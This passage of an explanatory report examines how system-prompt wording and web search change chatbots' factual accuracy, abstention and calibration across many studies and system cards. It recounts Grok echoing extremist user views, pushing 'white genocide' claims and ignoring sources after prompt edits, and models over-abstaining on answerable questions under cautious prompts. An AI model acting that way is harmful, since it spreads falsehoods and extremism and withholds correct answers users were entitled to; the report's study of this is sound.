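| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
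| Threshold rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| Threshold rule as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the points spelled out | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know, with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule plus a request for only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Every threshold in this table is the same, so a model that followed it would abstain equally often each time. Giving the model permission to abstain, without a threshold, produced more abstention than any version of the threshold rule alone. Once the "I abstain" line was added, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one point.

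A 91% abstention rate prevents nearly all errors, but it also removes most of the right answers. When forced to answer, these models got about 47 of every 100 questions right and 53 wrong. With the "I abstain" line, they gave about eight right answers and one or two wrong ones. An operator who counted only false answers would miss the loss of some 40 right answers per 100 questions.

GPT-4o also lost correct answers under a prompt that urged caution. Kumaran and colleagues first had it answer all 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then told it to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct option, and let it choose "5" to avoid an error. False answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. Of the answers it still gave, 69.1% were right. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have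 left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so its choice of what to skip was only a little better than chance. The warning was also untrue, since every question had a correct option. Because the prompt combined three changes, the experiment can't show which of them made the model so cautious.

The effect also varies widely between models. The cautious prompt produced abstention rates from 27% to 82% in the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed. They dropped a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%. An operator who switches models without changing the prompt could therefore go from a product that refuses most hard questions to one that answers nearly all of them. To hold the share of questions answered at a chosen level, an operator has to apply the threshold for answering in software outside the model.

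### Short answers

Requests for brevity are among the most common instructions in system prompts, partly because shorter answers are cheaper and faster to generate. The effect of these requests on accuracy depends on the question.

In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at the testing company Giskard tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish on questions drawn from reliable sources and from satire and misleading posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. A good reply rejects this premise, which comes from a joke, rather than naming Italy and describing a secret agreement. The researchers put either a neutral system prompt or a request for brevity before each question, using several phrasings so that the results would not depend on a single wording. Three language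 models judged the replies by majority vote, and at least two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

Requests for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. According to The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*, resistance fell a lot in Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, but stayed largely stable in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When users confidently asserted a false claim rather than asking about it, 10 of the 17 models became worse at rejecting it, by up to 15%. Operators can't control the user's tone, but they can remove a request for brevity.

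Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation that a false premise needs. This is plausible but incomplete, since "I don't know" is also short. In Moon's table, a request to reply in a few words cut abstention from 20% to 9%. The effect was far stronger in a model that Moon had trained to abstain below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" in front raised that to more than 93%. Asking for a few words seems to make a model more likely to answer, perhaps because most short replies in training data are answers. If so, an operator who combines "be brief" with "say when you don't know" can't assume that each instruction will work as it would alone.

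Brevity can also help, because a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% risk of being wrong, cutting a reply from 20 claims to 5 lowers the chance of at least one error from 33% to about 10%. *Phare* instead measured whether the model rejects a misleading question. Short answers may reduce errors when users mostly ask straightforward questions, but will probably increase them when users bring rumours to check.

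### Which sources and views to trust

An operator's instructions can also cause errors directly, by telling the model which claims to treat as true. The record of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, illustrates this more vividly than any controlled experiment.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that Grok briefly censored some sources in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. An instruction like this makes an answer incomplete or false even if the search works, because the model discards the pages that would have corrected the answer.

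On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and promised to review every change. In the same week, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change was responsible. Outsiders couldn't determine this without the full context that Grok received.

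xAI was more forthcoming in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. In its statement of 12 July, the company blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours and stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. It had tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible. Among them were lines that told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these led Grok to repeat the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. In effect the instructions had turned whatever a user wrote into a source to agree with.

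These episodes show that a few lines in a system prompt can change a product's answers within hours while the model stays the same. An error rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody counted the false replies or knows how many replies there were in total. The account of what happened also comes from xAI, which had good reason to blame a stray edit.

### Roles, tone and demands for accuracy

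Many operators begin a system prompt by giving the model a role, such as an experienced doctor or lawyer. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles, including professions and family relationships, on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. Adding a role did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Accuracy did rise when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but with 162 attempts at a question, some role will often hit the right answer by luck. The methods they tried for choosing a role in advance often did no better than a random choice. The models are now old, but the result still makes sense because giving a model a role adds no knowledge to its weights.

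Much the same should be true of simply telling a model to be accurate. A model that lacks a fact and is told "do not make mistakes" can abstain or search, if the harness permits either. Otherwise, it can only guess more carefully.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name everyone who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers, closed-book and with no option to abstain. Their main error rate is the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of distinct names in the model's list and the true list combined. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them plus one invented name, two of the four distinct names are errors, so the rate is 50%.

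For papers with at most two citations, the rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Citation counts stand in here for how often a paper appears in training text, and Zhong and colleagues found that highly cited papers do appear more often in two large open collections of such text.

The researchers then wrote an emotional and an authoritative version of the prompt for 1,004 of the papers and ran both on DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between citations and errors was −0.450 with the original prompt and −0.474 with each of the others, a difference well within chance. Errors therefore remained more common for less-cited papers under all three prompts. But a correlation can stay the same while every error rate rises or falls by the same amount, so these figures don't prove that rewording left the number of invented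 names unchanged. The test also covered only one model and didn't allow it to abstain, which is the response that instructions change most.

Changing the task affected accuracy much more than changing the tone. When GPT-4o was given four complete author lists to choose from, it picked the right one for most papers. Even on papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Its score dropped when the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they can't recall on demand. An operator with a database of candidate answers will gain more by asking the model to pick one than by asking it to try harder.

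The prompt's format also contributed to some of the invented names. It required a comma-separated list of authors and allowed no other reply. For papers with a single author, the models listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false.

### Which effects hold on recent models

The effect of permitting a model to abstain has the best support. It appears in GPT-4o and in open models from several developers, and the four commercial models from 2025 also abstained more when the prompt rewarded abstention. Moon cites three other studies from 2026 in which the way a prompt offered or requested abstention had a strong effect. The direction of the effect is therefore predictable, but its size and the number of right answers lost along with the wrong ones are not.

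Numerical thresholds have worked less well. The large commercial models changed their behavior in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and the small open ones barely changed. In earlier studies that Moon reviews, stated penalties changed abstention too little or not at all. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" may reduce false answers, but an operator shouldn't expect 90% of the remaining answers to be right.

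The direct evidence on instructions to be brief comes from early 2025, and some of the better models of that time already resisted the effect. Moon's 2026 results show an effect in the same direction, but only for small open models, so it is unclear whether the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models are still affected. The evidence on expert roles is older still, and the test of emotional and authoritative wording covers one model from 2025. Neither gives operators reason to expect that a change of tone will reduce errors.

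Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show that instructions to assert something false are still a danger in newer models. Knowing more does not protect a model against an instruction to ignore what it knows.

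## When models search the web, what it corrects and what it leaves wrong

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which a change of instructions can't do. To answer the question about company X by searching, a model has to decide to search, write a query, choose among the results, read them and write the answer, and it can go wrong at each step. A search can also replace a correct answer from memory with a false one from a page, so an operator who turns search on needs to know how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

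### Deciding to search

Most products let the model decide whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half ask about a single fact from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, the models' training ended before then. The other half ask about well-known facts, and every model got at least 98.5% of these right without search. All questions included the option "Not enough information to answer".

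The researchers ran five commercial products with and without their own search tools. Faults in the test software left usable search rates for only three of them.

| Share of questions on which the product searched | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recent news | 92% | 90% | 20% |
| Recent news, question contains a time word | 98% | 99% | 34% |
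| Recent news, question contains no time word | 82% | 77% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast usually searched when they needed to and almost never otherwise. Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83%, and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. Most of this gain came from questions they had declined to answer without search. False answers also fell, from about 14% of these questions to 3.5% for GPT-5 mini, and from 6.5% to 1.5% for Grok 4 Fast.

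Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered 42 correctly and answered 20 incorrectly. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, and the answer options included an easy way to abstain. An operator who gives a model both a search tool and permission to say "I don't know" may therefore get an abstention where a search would have found the answer. An instruction to search before abstaining might help, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test one.

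The wording of a question may also affect whether the model searches. About 58% of the news questions contain a year or a word such as "recent", "latest" or "current". GPT-5 mini failed to search on 2% of these and on 18% of the rest. So "Who runs company X?" may get an answer from memory when "Who currently runs company X?" would have triggered a search. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared different questions instead of rewording the same ones. Only one of the 200 questions about well-known facts contains a time word, so the test can't show whether such words also cause needless searches.

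Models sometimes answer from memory instead of searching, even when a question includes a time word. In the 2026 version of *Look It Up*, Kale rewrote questions such as "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021" to ask who holds the post now. All 288 questions in this set have answers that changed after the models' training. In August 2026 tests, four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and every answer given without a search was wrong.

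A model with web search can fail because it doesn't search, or it can search and still answer incorrectly. GPT-5 got 71.4% of the 288 questions right, which leaves about 82 failures. In 23 of those failures, it never searched. On the 265 questions where it did search, it was right about 78% of the time, so a harness that forced a search every time might have raised its overall accuracy to about 78%. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 36 questions, which is about 40% of its failures. Getting the models to search when they need to would help both, but most of the remaining errors happen after the search begins.

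### From the query to the answer

Kale's examples show how each later step can fail. One model was asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The question was suitable for search and the search engine worked, but the model wrote a bad query, "OKF CEO", which left out the year. It found Renata Avila and gave her name, when the correct answer was Pavel Richter.

In another case, the query was fine but the source was outdated. A model searched for "Mozambique president in 1996" and named Samora Machel, relying on a newspaper article from 1975. The article was accurate when it came out, but Joaquim Chissano held the office in 1996.

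The third example is a reading error. A model was asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place. It found a list of host cities that included the right answer, Paris in 2024, but picked the wrong line and answered Tokyo.

Products also differ in which sites they retrieve. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) ran three models with search on real users' questions and counted the websites each retrieved. On questions with a verifiable answer, GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different sites, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 4,950 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5,844. GPT-5.4 also had the largest share of highly credible sources, at 77%, compared with 67% for Claude and 63% for Gemini. The credibility ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers only Western sources. They apply to whole sites, so a highly rated newspaper can still have an outdated article, as the case of Mozambique shows.

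### How many answers search corrects and spoils

Kale asked models the same 783 questions with search off and on. The questions were about facts settled before the models' training ended, so the models could already know the answers. With search on, they could search at most twice per question. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer or an accepted variant. The first two rows of the table cover all 783 questions, and the next three cover only those on which the model searched.

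| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts: right, search off | 52.3% | 41.4% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Older facts: right, search on | 84.6% | 74.7% | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 246 | 295 | 309 | 262 |
| Right answers spoiled | 26 | 33 | 22 | 28 |
| Wrong both times | 117 | 143 | 109 | 110 |
| Calibration error, search off | 10 points | 14 points | 10 points | 8 points |
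| Calibration error, search on | 27 points | 26 points | 17 points | 21 points |
| Recent changes: right, search on | 68.4% | 60.8% | 71.4% | 66.2% |

In all four models, search corrected far more answers than it made wrong. The weaker models gained most, which narrowed the gap between them and the stronger ones. Each model still had more than a hundred answers that were wrong both with and without search.

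The counts for the two larger models don't match their reported accuracy. If search corrects 309 of GPT-5's answers and makes 22 correct ones wrong, its accuracy should rise by 287 out of 783, or 37 percentage points, but the reported rise is 15 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts imply a rise of 30 points, but the reported rise is 14. GPT-5 mini's counts are also somewhat off, implying 28 points against a reported 32. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's implied and reported rises agree, at 33 points, so its counts are the safest to rely on.

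They give a rough idea of when a search is worth making. On the questions that Haiku searched, search corrected 67% of the answers that were wrong from memory and spoiled 14% of those that were right. If *q* is the chance that the answer from memory is right, a search changes the chance of a right answer by

$$0.67\,(1-q) \;-\; 0.14\,q$$

This is positive as long as *q* is below about 83%. If the model would get a question right 40% of the time, a search adds about 35 points. If it would get the question right 95% of the time, a search at the same rates would lose about 10 points. The true loss is probably smaller, since most pages state well-known facts correctly. But the calculation shows why an operator shouldn't force a search on every question, and why it is sensible for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to hold back from searching on well-known facts.

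Kale also reports that accuracy falls as the number of searches rises. On the older facts, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time with no search, 85% with one and 71% with two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm. But models may simply search more when a question is hard, in which case accuracy would fall as searches increased even if every search helped. The counts of spoiled answers are better evidence of harm because they compare the same question with and without search.

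Money is a minor consideration for most operators. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $10 per thousand searches, which came to about one cent per question.

### Stated confidence after a search

The models also gave a confidence figure with each answer, and calibration error rose in all four when search was on. According to Kale, web access made them overconfident, raising their stated confidence even when the search had not settled the question.

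Overconfidence alone can't explain the size of the increase. GPT-5 got 90.7% of its answers right, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, overconfidence could have produced a calibration error of at most 9.3 points. The reported error is 17 points. For GPT-5 mini, the maximum is 15.4 points and the reported error is 27. Either the models were underconfident on some groups of answers, which also adds to calibration error, or some of the figures are wrong.

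The finding that models' confidence became a worse guide to accuracy after a search may still hold, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. An operator who wants to use confidence to decide when to search should ask for it before the search, when the calibration error was 8 to 14 points. Ceron and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more if it had searched the web, which is reasonable only if those answers are more accurate.

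### Why some tests find a large gain and others find none

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions than Kale's, which need only one fact each. Its test, TREKBench-Wild, contains 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing collections. Many of the questions require a model to combine information from several pages. The researchers ran 13 models on the test with high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model think for longer before it answers.

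| Right answers on TREKBench-Wild | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.4 could answer almost half of these questions from memory because many of the "fast-changing" facts date from before its cutoff at the end of August 2025. Search helped all 13 models, but the two smallest gains, of 2 and 4 points, went to open models that were also weak without search, since a model gains little from web pages if it can't work out what they imply.

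Reasoning effort mattered about as much as search for GPT-5.4, which scored 44.4% with search but without high effort, and 48.6% closed-book with high effort. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning effort made almost no difference when search was on. An operator who turns search on but lowers reasoning effort to save money could therefore lose most of the benefit with GPT-5.4 but little of it with Claude Opus 4.6.

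Long answers with citations are harder still. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, in conversations with two follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where the researchers checked whether the code used packages and functions that exist. A judging model then opened the cited sources, including PDF files, and checked each claim for reference failures, where the cited source doesn't exist or is the wrong one, and content failures, where the source doesn't support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but told the user that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change.

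With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. These rates are the share of responses that failed for programming and the share of claims that failed for the other three subjects. Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for research questions.

| Share of claims on research questions | Search off | Search on |
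|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking: reference failures | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking: content failures | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: reference failures | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: content failures | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures in both models, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's content failures and 65% of Claude's. In percentage points, content failures fell as much as reference failures in GPT-5.2 and more in Claude, but they were so common without search that many remained. With search on, GPT-5.2's citations nearly always lead to a real paper, but about half the time the paper doesn't support the claim.

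Fan and colleagues offer two reasons. Many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might see only a title and summary and fill in the rest. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to read in full, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If so, GPT-5.2 made more claims it couldn't check because it chose more scholarly sources. The judge was also less reliable on content, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of content decisions and 97% of reference decisions in a check of about 120 claims.

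Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer also came up again later in the conversation, because its earlier text was part of the context.

Ceron and colleagues found the least benefit. They took their questions from real chatbot conversations, such as whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode and which foods are high in protein. For questions with a verifiable answer, they scored factuality with an automatic fact-checker that splits each response into claims and searches Google for evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 0.890 without search and 0.896 with it, where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916, even though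 it had the lowest share of credible sources. They tested only whether search improved scores, so Claude's drop may be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict because the tests measure different things. The next table compares one model from each test. In the first two rows, abstentions count as failures.

| Test and model | Questions | What counts as a failure | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
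| Kale, GPT-5 | Older facts with a date | Answer doesn't match the reference | 24.5% | 9.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Fast-changing facts | Judge rejects the answer | 51.4% | 29.9% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Research questions | Source is missing or doesn't support the claim | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Ceron and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Everyday factual questions | Shortfall from a perfect factuality score | 11.0% | 10.4% |

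The type of question explains much of the difference. Everyday questions mostly concern common knowledge, which a current model has already learned, so search has little left to correct and can still turn a right answer wrong. At Haiku's rates in Kale's test, a model that is right 89% of the time from memory would lose about 5 points by searching every time. The comparison is loose because Ceron and colleagues scored claims rather than whole answers, but it makes a result near zero unsurprising.

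Scoring explains most of the remaining difference. Fan and colleagues count a true statement as a failure if the model can't point to a page that supports it. A model without search has to recall its citations from memory, which is much harder than recalling facts, so its failure rate is very high and search lowers it a lot. The fact-checker that Ceron and colleagues used doesn't require a citation, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects some true claims, no model can score 1 and a small real gain would be hard to see.

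Search helps most with facts that have changed since training, obscure details and answers that need citations. It may do little to improve accuracy on general questions about health or cooking, though the links still let a user check the answer.

### Whether the search or the reading is at fault

Kale and Hu and colleagues also tried to find out which step caused the errors that remained, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions.

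Two annotators in Kale's study assigned one cause to each wrong answer that followed a search. Depending on the model and the set of questions, bad queries accounted for 39–60% of these errors, bad sources for 23–53%, and misreading good evidence for only 7–17%. Bad queries were the larger problem for older facts, where a missing year can ruin a search, while bad sources were about as important as bad queries for recent changes. The exact shares are doubtful because GPT-5's shares for recent changes add up to 107%, and Kale reports a sample of 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, although GPT-5's accuracy implies that it gave only about 73.

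Hu and colleagues used an automatic procedure with reruns. After they had set aside questions with faulty reference answers, it worked as follows for each wrong answer:

1. Check whether the search results contained the pages with the answer, or other pages with the same information.
2. If they didn't, have a judging model read the queries. Poor queries count as a query failure, and good queries that found nothing useful count as a retrieval failure.
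3. Whatever the outcome, give the model only the right pages and ask again. If it still fails, it can't interpret the evidence.
4. If it succeeds, ask once more with the right pages mixed in among the other search results. If it now fails, the other pages distracted it.

For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved a bad query or missing evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used a substitute search tool in this test, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one failure can have both kinds of cause. The main problem was distraction, where the models had the right page but followed a different one. Human reviewers agreed closely with the procedure's labels.

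Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies classify errors. The model that named Samora Machel relied on an article from 1975, and Kale counts this as a source failure. Hu and colleagues would count it as distraction if the search had also returned a page that named Chissano, because the model would have had the right evidence and not used it. Kale couldn't tell these cases apart because the built-in search tools don't show the full list of results, so some of Kale's source failures may be reading failures.

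The procedure used by Hu and colleagues skews the result in the opposite direction. When the right pages were missing from the original search, the researchers added them before the last rerun. A failure can therefore count as a problem after retrieval even though the missing page was enough to cause the original error. This raises the share of failures counted that way, but it can't explain the whole result, since about 72% of GPT-5.4's failures involved no fault in the query or the search.

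The tests also differed in their questions and in how much searching they allowed. Kale allowed two searches for a question that one good page can answer, so one bad query could waste half of them. Hu and colleagues let newer models search at length on questions that need several pages. A model that searches more is more likely to find the right page, but it also collects more pages that contradict that page. Kale's diagnosis can therefore be correct for quick lookups, and Hu and colleagues' for longer research.

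Hu and colleagues built a second test to study distraction without the effects of a changing web. It used fixed sets of documents for the same 144 questions. They kept the number and length of the misleading documents similar and varied their type. GPT-5.4 mini, answering directly from the documents, scored as follows.

| Documents in the context | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the right pages | 70.8% |
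| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| Plus falsified pages with suspicious web addresses | 43.1% |
| The same documents with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did fairly little damage, since a model can often use the newest page. This fails when the newest page is about something else. A 2026 page that names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards is recent and may be accurate, but it doesn't answer a question about everyone who has won one, including sound engineers. An article about the new head of company X's European subsidiary could cause the same kind of mistake.

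The falsified pages were either old articles with a new date or correct articles in which a language model had replaced a name. The drop when the addresses were removed suggests that GPT-5.4 mini had judged the pages partly by where they came from. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the labels but not the text. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and falsified pages lowered it by 23.6 points. A false statement is therefore more dangerous on a site that looks respectable than on an obviously dubious one.

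With page addresses visible, asking the model to judge each document before answering raised its accuracy on falsified pages from 43.1% to 57.6%. With ordinary distracting pages, accuracy fell slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%, so the extra step is useful mainly where an operator expects deliberate misinformation. Even with only the right pages, the model missed 29% of the questions. Some of these failures may come from outdated reference answers. In the web test, most of the faulty reference answers were wrong because the facts had changed since they were written.

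### Browsing figures in the developers' own reports

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives two hallucination rates for gpt-5-main, the fast model in ChatGPT at the time: 9.6% with browsing and 47% without. The rates come from different tests, so although readers often compare them, they don't show that browsing removes four fifths of the errors. The 9.6% is OpenAI's figure for the share of false claims in long answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. The 47% is the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short answers.

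The 9.6% is still useful as a measure of what search leaves wrong in a real product. OpenAI counted 5.9 correct claims per response from gpt-5-main, which at that error rate means roughly 0.6 false ones, and 11.6% of responses contained a major error. For the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were false and 4.8% of responses contained a major error. OpenAI gives no figures for the same prompts with browsing off.

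The card has three tests of long answers, and OpenAI ran each on the same questions with browsing off and with browsing on. Two tests use questions from LongFact, one set about broad concepts and the other about specific people, places and things. The third uses requests for biographies from FActScore. In all three, o3 checked the claims with its own browsing tool.

| Share of claims that are false | Browsing off | Browsing on |
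|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking: concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking: people, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking: biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3: concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3: people, places and things | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3: biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies but a much smaller share of those in answers about broad concepts. This fits the results from outside researchers, since details of one person's life are rarer in training data than explanations of general ideas. The choice of model can matter more than the search tool, because on all three tests gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it.

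Web search has its largest effect on SimpleQA. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right without the web, and Fan and colleagues cite a figure of 95.1% with web search. Since a few SimpleQA questions are faulty, that leaves almost no room for improvement. Depending on the test, browsing can remove about 40 failures per hundred questions or fewer than one false claim per hundred for the same model.

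Later figures are harder to compare. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying a report by the news site Mashable on OpenAI's documentation for that model, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It also reports that browsing lowers GPT-5.2's rate. The 16.8% is nearly four times the 4.5% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5's reasoning model on ChatGPT prompts with browsing, so neither figure is very informative without knowing how it was measured.

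Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which doesn't show whether search would correct the newer model's additional wrong answers. The comparisons by outside researchers don't show this either, because they covered only models older than both Mythos 5.1 and the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

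## The same model with a different search pipeline

Two products can run the same model with search turned on and give it different texts to read. One search engine finds pages that another misses. The harness determines how many results the model receives, whether they are whole pages or short extracts (snippets), and how often the model may search. The engine and these settings make up the search pipeline. When researchers changed the pipeline but not the model, accuracy varied by as much as 42 percentage points.

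### When a search tool makes a model worse

Hu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B on the 144 questions in TREKBench-Wild with four search tools. Most of GPT-5.4's losses were on questions from InfoDeepSeek, one of the benchmark's three source collections. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Search tool | Qwen3.8-27B, all questions | GPT-5.4, all questions | GPT-5.4, 31 InfoDeepSeek questions | GPT-5.4, other 113 questions |
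|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 48.6% | 17 right | 53 right |
| DuckDuckGo | 31.9% | 36.1% | 5 right | 47 right |
| Tavily | 40.3% | 41.0% | 6 right | 53 right |
| Anthropic's search | 47.2% | 43.1% | 10 right | 52 right |
| OpenAI's search | 42.4% | 70.1% | 24 right | 77 right |

Qwen gained from every tool. GPT-5.4 gained only from OpenAI's and did worse with each of the others than with no search at all.

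Hu and colleagues gave the models one function for searching the web and another for opening a page. Any model can use DuckDuckGo, a public search engine, or Tavily, a search service for AI agents. Many AI companies' own search tools don't work with every model, so the researchers used a second model as a go-between. Qwen, for example, sent its request to a GPT model, which ran OpenAI's search and returned only a list of results, with no answer or reasoning. GPT-5.4 could use OpenAI's search directly, so the last row of the table compares two different set-ups.

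Qwen answered only a sixth of the questions correctly from memory, so relying on search could displace few correct answers. GPT-5.4 answered almost half correctly from memory, but with Tavily it scored about the same as Qwen. It seems to have relied on the search results for many questions it could have answered correctly from memory.

A better search engine probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's advantage with OpenAI's tool. When Qwen received OpenAI's results through the go-between, it answered only three more questions correctly than with Tavily. Either Qwen could not use the better results, or GPT-5.4 benefits from something that a bare list of results leaves out. The comparison does not include GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's search through a go-between, which would help to separate these explanations. Gemini models did slightly better on average through a go-between than with Google's own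 search, so using one is not always harmful.

The InfoDeepSeek questions may also have been unusually sensitive to the set-up. GPT-5.4 answered 17 of them from memory with high reasoning effort but only 4 with the ordinary setting. If a substituted tool led it to reason less before answering, its score would fall even if the search results were good. The InfoDeepSeek prompt, unlike those for the other two collections, did not state which year the answer should be for.

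### A simple pipeline that beat built-in search

Kale found the opposite pattern. On 288 questions about recent changes, a simple external pipeline beat the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide for their own models. The pipeline ran a Google search for each question and had the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, without opening any pages. The model then answered from this summary with its built-in search turned off.

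| Right answers on recent changes | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in search | 68.4% | 60.8% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| Built-in search, only questions on which the model searched | 78% | 67% | 78% | 71% |
| Google pipeline | 87.8% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 88.1% |

The Google pipeline always searches, whereas with built-in search the model decides whether to search. The middle row, calculated from Kale's figures, estimates how the models would have scored with built-in search if they had searched every time. That would have closed half of the gap for GPT-5 mini but only a fifth to a third of it for the other three models, so most of the gap for those three came from what happened after they decided to search.

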